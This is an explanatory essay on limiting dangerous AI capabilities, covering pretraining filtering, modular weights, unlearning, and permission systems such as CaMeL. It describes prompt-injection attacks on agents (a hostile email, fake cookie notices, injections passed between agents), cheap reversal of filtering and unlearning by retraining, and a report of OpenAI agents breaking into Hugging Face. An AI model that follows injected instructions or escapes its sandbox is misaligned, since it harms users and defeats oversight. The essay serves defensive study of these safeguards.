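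Token filtering seems compatible with later training a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject, although one might expect the missing knowledge to make this harder. After refusal training, the model with blank markers refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to distinguish unfamiliar text from familiar text. The model trained on filtered documents did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

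### Protein models

Developers of biological AI already rely on filtering. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences much as chatbots learn from text. They help scientists design drugs and vaccines but might also help someone design a pathogen, and developers usually publish the weights.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with and without viral proteins in the data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. In one test, models rank mutations by their effect on a protein, and the score is the ranking's correlation with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered version and by only 0.071 for a filtered version. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23.

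The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families. Filtering greatly reduced the largest model's accuracy on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but hardly changed its accuracy on the family that includes influenza. A filter that looks successful on average can therefore have little effect on a model's knowledge of a particular pathogen.

The filtering was also cheap to reverse. Further training on the removed sequences restored almost all the lost performance, and the computing time cost $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. For proteins, an attacker usually has the data, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

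Recovery took more resources as model size increased, and the researchers think this could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They also found that removing some viral families had little effect on the model's performance on others. The model apparently could not use related viruses to make up for the missing ones, which is a good reason to restrict access to the most dangerous sequences themselves.

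### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering gives every user the same gap in the model's knowledge. A developer who wanted to offer virology to some customers and nuclear physics to others would have to train a separate model for each combination. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which trains one model with parts that the developer can switch off.

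Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a block called an MLP, which processes one token at a time. GRAM adds a few much smaller blocks beside it, one for each restricted subject. With four subjects, the output is

core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + m₃ × module₃(x) + m₄ × module₄(x)

Here *x* is the input to the layer, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

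During training, a batch of virology papers passes through both the core and the virology module. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only half the time, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. On general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes also active, which teaches the core to work with or without it. Each module can be kept or removed, so a single training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations.

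The researchers tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module off, models from 50 million to 5 billion weights predicted text on that subject about as badly as models trained on filtered data. When half the training data had no subject labels, GRAM removed the forbidden subjects much better than filtering did. An ordinary model would have matched GRAM on those subjects after only 60% of its training, but would have needed 85% to match the filtered models. A filter misses unlabelled virology text, so the model learns from it as general text. In GRAM, the virology module seems to absorb much of that text because it is already the part of the model best suited to the subject.

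Roland and colleagues attacked these models only mildly, retraining them on about half a million tokens of forbidden text, about 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. They measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

GRAM would protect a published model only if the developer deleted the restricted modules before release. On a developer's own servers, the modules would remain in storage, and a thief who copied all the weights would get them too. But a jailbreak could not switch on a module that the server had left off, so this would be a design restriction for anyone who can only send prompts. The developer could still let vetted customers use the capability.

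### Unlearning

An alternative is to train a model on everything and remove the dangerous knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. One method, RMU, trains the model so that dangerous text produces random-looking activations while other text produces the usual ones. Circuit breaking works similarly. Another method, MaxEnt, makes the model's predictions on dangerous text as uncertain as possible.

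These results weaken when somebody trains the model again. Rathi and Radford found that RMU initially left their models much worse at predicting medical text than filtering did, but its effect wore off faster with retraining. To return to normal, the model with blank markers needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text as the largest RMU model, while the model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. Roland and colleagues found that a little retraining reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

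O'Brien and colleagues showed that circuit breaking had left knowledge of risky biology in their models. When they retrained the circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia text with no special biology content, the models' scores on risky biology quickly recovered. Text of this kind could hardly have taught them the subject again from scratch. The same retraining did not change the filtered models' scores.

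Unlearning probably hides knowledge because the training only has to change the model's activations or answers on a sample of dangerous text. A small change that blocks access to a fact does this just as well as erasing the fact would. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who described such changes as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there.

Hiding a fact without removing it is still useful protection against customers who can't retrain the model. Circuit breaking is closer to a refusal than to a missing ability, but it also protected against misuse of facts supplied in the prompt, which filtering the training data did not.

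### Cyber skills in Anthropic's models

Anthropic has tried milder measures on models it sells. When it launched Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, that is, to lower them relative to its other abilities.

Opus 4.7's results are consistent with modest success. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* interprets Anthropic's evaluations as showing that the model is more capable than Opus 4.6 in general but about equal to it in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a 48.6% success rate for Opus 4.7 on its expert-level cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, scored 68.6%. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from the experiment, because no comparison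 with a normally trained version of Opus 4.7 is available. Opus 4.7 also still has substantial cyber ability, since it solved nearly half of the expert tasks.

For its next two Opus models, Anthropic left out deliberate practice. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) compares both with Mythos 5, with the safeguards switched off:

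| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exploits of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Working exploits in 250 attempts on Firefox's JavaScript engine | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Open-source targets where the model at least caused a crash (OSS-Fuzz) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets with a complete exploit (OSS-Fuzz) | 0 | 4 | 13 |
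| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was thus far better at writing exploits than Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had not deliberately trained either model to do it. Anthropic attributes the improvement to greater general ability, which is plausible because Opus 5 also improved greatly at ordinary programming. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic also did not optimise for cyber work, fits this pattern. It is smaller and has weaker general skills, and it produced no full exploits on ExploitBench. According to The Decoder's coverage of GPT-5.5, the AI Security Institute sees a wider trend of cyberattack skills emerging as a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy.

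Anthropic had never removed the skill, so strictly speaking it didn't return. Opus 5 presumably still learned from a great deal of writing about security during pretraining. Leaving out cyber exercises is a much weaker measure than filtering out the subject, so the results provide little evidence of what a thorough filter could do.

The omission may still have helped. Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on one programming benchmark, and Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. If exploit writing depended only on general programming ability, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 should have been about equally good at it, but Opus 5 wrote a quarter fewer full exploits on ExploitBench and 41% fewer on the Firefox test. The models may also differ in other ways that matter for exploits. Outside exploit writing, the gap varied by test. Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 on the multi-stage attack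 scenarios but almost as good at finding flaws, and the AI Security Institute judged the two similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once inside. An early version of Opus 5 completed one simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts.

Anthropic did not consider the remaining gap with Mythos a sufficient safeguard, so it put classifiers on Opus 5 that block exploit writing and penetration testing but allow the model to look for flaws in source code. It expected these classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. A large gap lets Anthropic be less strict, but the company has to measure it again for every new model. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all its cyber evaluations.

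### Facts and skills

Filtering training data works best on knowledge that appears in few documents and that a model can't easily deduce from anything else. One example question in *Deep Ignorance* is about which mutations researchers observed in a particular bird flu experiment. The answer is in a few papers, and a model that was not trained on them can only guess.

To remove a model's ability to write exploits, a developer would have to make it worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Writing an exploit involves reading code, working out what the program does with unexpected input, and trying different approaches until one works. Debugging requires much the same skills.

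Most abilities probably lie in between. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories with some topics left out. A model that had read no stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training, because stories about deadlines are mostly like other stories. The researchers warn that a clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. Their cybersecurity module is not evidence against this, because they tested whether the model could predict the text of security research papers, not whether it could break into computer systems.

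Filtering is also a poor way to change how a model tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that removed toxic text from the training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suggest that a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge, and that it may need some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it.

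A model that reasons better could work out some of the facts removed from its training data. In the experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size, which is encouraging. But the largest model had 6.9 billion weights, and none was comparable to current models that can reason for hours and run their own calculations. Such a model might reconstruct some of the missing virology from the chemistry and cell biology that the filter left in. It would have more difficulty reconstructing the outcome of an experiment, because the facts it knows may be consistent with several outcomes.

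Besides facts, making a biological weapon takes skills such as planning and solving problems in the laboratory. A model can still give general help with these after its training data has been filtered. Filtering could still stop a novice who lacks one essential piece of information and can't find it elsewhere.

### The price of leaving something out

A filter removes knowledge from a model for all of its users. The topics in WMDP-Bio include viral vectors, which doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The protein models with less knowledge of dangerous viruses would also be less useful for designing vaccines against them. The loss would be worse in cybersecurity, where defenders need to write exploits to find out which flaws matter.

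Developers also earn money from these capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on several of its models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic can grant these requests by loosening the classifiers, which would not work if training had removed the capabilities.

A pretraining filter that removes too little is also harder to correct than one that removes too much. In June, Anthropic needed about two weeks to train a classifier against the bypass of Fable 5. But if a pretraining filter misses something important, the developer has no equally reliable fix short of training a new model, because unlearning tends to hide knowledge without erasing it. If the filter removes too much, the developer can add the knowledge back with further training. Maiwald and colleagues' retrained protein models performed about as well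 on viral proteins as models that had never been filtered, though they did slightly worse on other proteins. Because knowledge is easier to add after training than to remove, developers have a reason to filter too much at first.

Selective access is also less difficult than it seems, because a developer could train one filtered model and give vetted customers a small set of extra weights, known as an adapter, that contains the missing subject. In Roland and colleagues' tests, adapters worked about as well as GRAM for one subject at a time but generally got worse when several were active together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler option, a database of restricted knowledge that the model can consult only when it works for a trusted user. They found that a filtered model can still use facts it receives in the prompt, which is a weakness of filtering but would allow the database to serve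 legitimate researchers.

No leading commercial model is publicly documented as using any of these arrangements. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but that none had detailed precisely what they removed or how they checked the effect. Some filters have purposes other than removing dangerous capabilities. The developers of the language model Beam removed sexual content and personal data but left filters for individual kinds of harm to future versions (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

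## Restricting an agent's tools and permissions

Developers can also restrict what a model can do without changing what it knows. This matters most for agents, which are models connected to tools such as email, file storage or a web browser. To send an email, for example, the model outputs a text request, and ordinary software either carries it out or doesn't. A developer can write rules into that software about which tools the agent may use, which data it may read and which actions it may take. The boxes that safety writers proposed before 2020 were an extreme version of this, with almost no permitted actions.

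An attacker can sometimes get past a classifier by rewording the content. A permission rule instead checks a fact that rewording doesn't change, such as whether an email's address is on a list. The rule may still be badly written, but a programmer can read it and see what it allows.

Permission rules are particularly useful against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The model receives the user's request and the hidden instructions as a single stream of text, and nobody knows a reliable way to make it obey only the user. A classifier could look for hidden instructions, but Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls detecting 99% of attacks a failing grade, because attackers will search for the 1% that get through. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*,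 describe inspecting content as an arms race and prefer to track where each piece of data came from.

### CaMeL and a hostile email

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design and closed it in 2025 with a system called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning).

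Suppose a user tells an email assistant, "Find the latest email about the budget meeting and send the requested file to the address in the email." The user's firm allows files to be sent only to Bob and Carol. That email is from an attacker, who asks for the payroll file, gives an outside address, and also orders the assistant to forward the whole inbox.

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: get the email, extract the file name, extract the address, fetch the file, send it.
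2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For the two extraction steps it passes the email to the quarantined model, which can only return a file name and an address. The order to forward the inbox does nothing, because the program has no such step and the model that reads the order has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The file name and the address came from an untrusted email, so they are untrusted too, as is anything the program derives from them.
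4. Before the interpreter sends the file, it runs the rule for sending email. The outside address is not in the permitted set, so the interpreter refuses.

Even if the hostile email completely misled the quarantined model, the assistant does not send the payroll file. Under Willison's original design, which had no labels or rules, the assistant would have sent the file to the attacker.

The attacker might instead give Carol's address, hoping to embarrass the firm. A rule that checks only the recipient would let the payroll file through. The firm would also need a rule that checks whether the recipient may read the file. CaMeL supports such rules, but someone has to write them.

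### How many tasks it completes

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, and 35 attack goals to hide in the material the agent reads. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks under its security rules in an early evaluation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to an undefended agent's.

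Later tests by other groups were less favourable to CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. The researchers' own system completed 59 but didn't stop every attack. They had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the comparison, which may explain some of the harmless tasks it failed to complete.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL on the 21 Slack tasks with its data rules on and off. With the rules off, hostile text can change an address but can't add a step, because the plan is still fixed.

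| Model | Tasks completed, rules on | Tasks completed, rules off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 | 13 |

The rules therefore reduce success on these tasks much more than the fixed plan did. Garby and colleagues likewise report that enabling them halves CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. This is probably because many ordinary requests resemble attacks. To pay the bill in an email, an agent needs the account number from that email, and a rule based only on the number's source can't distinguish a legitimate number from a fraudulent one.

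The interpreter can ask the user to approve such cases, but people who get many of these requests start to approve them all. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this problem. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, suggest asking less often: allow read-only actions after a basic check, ask for a quick confirmation when the agent changes the user's own files, and keep the full checks for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders.

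Fixing the plan in advance also has a drawback, because the agent can't add a step when it finds something unexpected. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without data rules on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

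The difficulty is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, since the plan has to cover every pop-up and failed click in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote programs with about 40 branches each, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of each program was fallback code that never ran. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction.

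Developers may need to accept this drawback even if their model resists every attack in a fixed test. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, but those attacks were fixed in advance. The researchers point to a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt beat every leading model.

### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is honest. It protects users from hostile emails and web pages, but it doesn't protect other people from the user. If the user asks for something harmful and the permitted tools can do it, the privileged model can write a plan for it, unless its training makes it refuse.

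CaMeL also does not check what the agent tells the user. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF containing an instruction, disguised as a system message, to forward the file to an outside address. The agent might repeat the instruction in its summary, and the user might follow it.

Hostile text can also influence which part of a fixed plan runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a sensible plan for browsing the web includes a step that closes cookie notices. If an attacker puts a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, the agent will click on it and land on the attacker's site without departing from its plan. A rule can't easily prevent this, because the same click may close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

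The labels can miss information too. Garby and colleagues describe a program that should keep a bank balance secret. A simplified version sets a variable called "rich" to true, changes it to false if the balance is low, and sends an email if the variable is still true. When the balance is high, the program skips the second step, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret and allows the email, which reveals that the balance is high. An attacker who can't change the plan can't insert this code, so the flaw matters mainly when the planner happens to write similar code or when the request itself is hostile.

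Garby and colleagues built a successor to CaMeL with computer-checked proofs that, under stated assumptions, labels follow the data correctly. Their agent, with its rules always on, did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules off, and it resisted 1,294 of 1,296 attacks.

CaMeL's protection also doesn't carry over when agents give each other instructions. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, a coordinating agent collected data on job applicants and asked a second agent to send a summary to a colleague. The data contained a hidden order to email everything to an outsider. The order never reached the coordinator's planner, but the program the planner wrote pasted the summary into the second agent's instructions. The second agent's planner treated those instructions as a trusted request and followed them. Each agent was running CaMeL correctly. The researchers'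 remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels and keep the labels attached. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with separate channels.

Two other designs from 2026 check the program before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the plan into a simple mathematical model and tests every path through it against rules such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and tries again. The method can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops.

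In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its programs in a version of Scala. Secret data is kept inside a wrapper, and the compiler rejects any program that might send the contents to a file or the network. A list of permitted actions would miss some of these leaks, since an agent can read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in another. The researchers found no significant loss in task performance. Unlike CaMeL, which trusts its planner, this design treats the agent's main model as a possible attacker, so it also addresses the early safety writers' worry about an AI with bad aims of its own. The protection covers only what the model does through the checked programs, and it depends on the compiler and the surrounding library being sound.

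### A prescriber with eight medicines

Utah is testing narrow permissions in medicine. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues new acne prescriptions to adults. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the AI may choose among only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the software scores the acne, picks a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The pilot also excludes severe acne, all oral drugs, and patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

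The short list of approved treatments limits the damage from a mistake. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and pharmacies already sell some of the drugs without a prescription. Nobody has to prove that the AI understands stronger drugs, because it can't prescribe them. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports Nolla's statement that the system cannot go beyond its approved treatments, but public accounts don't explain how the software enforces this.

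Utah relies on doctors to ensure that the AI picks the right cream and that the patient has acne and not something worse, because the list doesn't ensure either. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 400 patients after it does. They then check at least 10% each month. Nolla must also report harmful reactions within 24 hours. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards required to practise medicine on its own.

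Utah can change the list at any time. In an earlier pilot, which let another company's AI renew prescriptions, the state removed two drugs after the medical licensing board objected. Removing an item from a list is much easier than removing knowledge from a trained model. The state could add items just as easily, and Nolla hopes to handle a much wider range of medical decisions.

### Agents that need broad access

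A prescriber can be useful with eight permitted choices, but a programming agent needs to run commands on a computer, and a single command can read, change or send almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) tested two permission systems adapted to agents with this kind of access. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks, and one of them, Progent, cut the agents' usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. The other borrowed CaMeL's main idea but not its full design, so its result is weak evidence about CaMeL itself. The results suggest that rules designed for tools with clear purposes, such as sending an email, don't transfer easily to a command line.

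The rules also have to anticipate the harm. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), researchers inserted malicious actions directly, as if an attacker had already taken over the model, and relied on software outside the model to stop them. The software blocked every attempt to steal data, but attacks of other kinds succeeded in 18 of the 609 test cases. Four of these deleted files, which the software allowed because no rule forbade reading a file and then deleting it.

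Restricting permissions does little to prevent harmful text answers, since a chatbot with no tools can still explain how to make a weapon. Preventing those answers requires refusals, classifiers or a model that lacks the relevant knowledge.

All these rules depend on the software that enforces them, and an agent that is very good at finding security flaws may find one in that software. OpenAI rebuilt much of its internal research system after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three barriers around models in training: sandboxes that limit what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network controls that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has also reduced its systems' permanent access and removed shared services that might be vulnerable,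 according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The work caused significant costs and delays.

OpenAI concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It tests its sandbox by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. This is a good test against models of similar ability, but it may miss flaws that a stronger model would find. OpenAI therefore also monitors what the models do, which helps only if the monitoring doesn't fail when the sandbox does. In August it estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

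During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model's alignment. After release, OpenAI has to depend more on the model's own behavior, because customers give the model access to their files, accounts and the internet, and it could do little for them otherwise.
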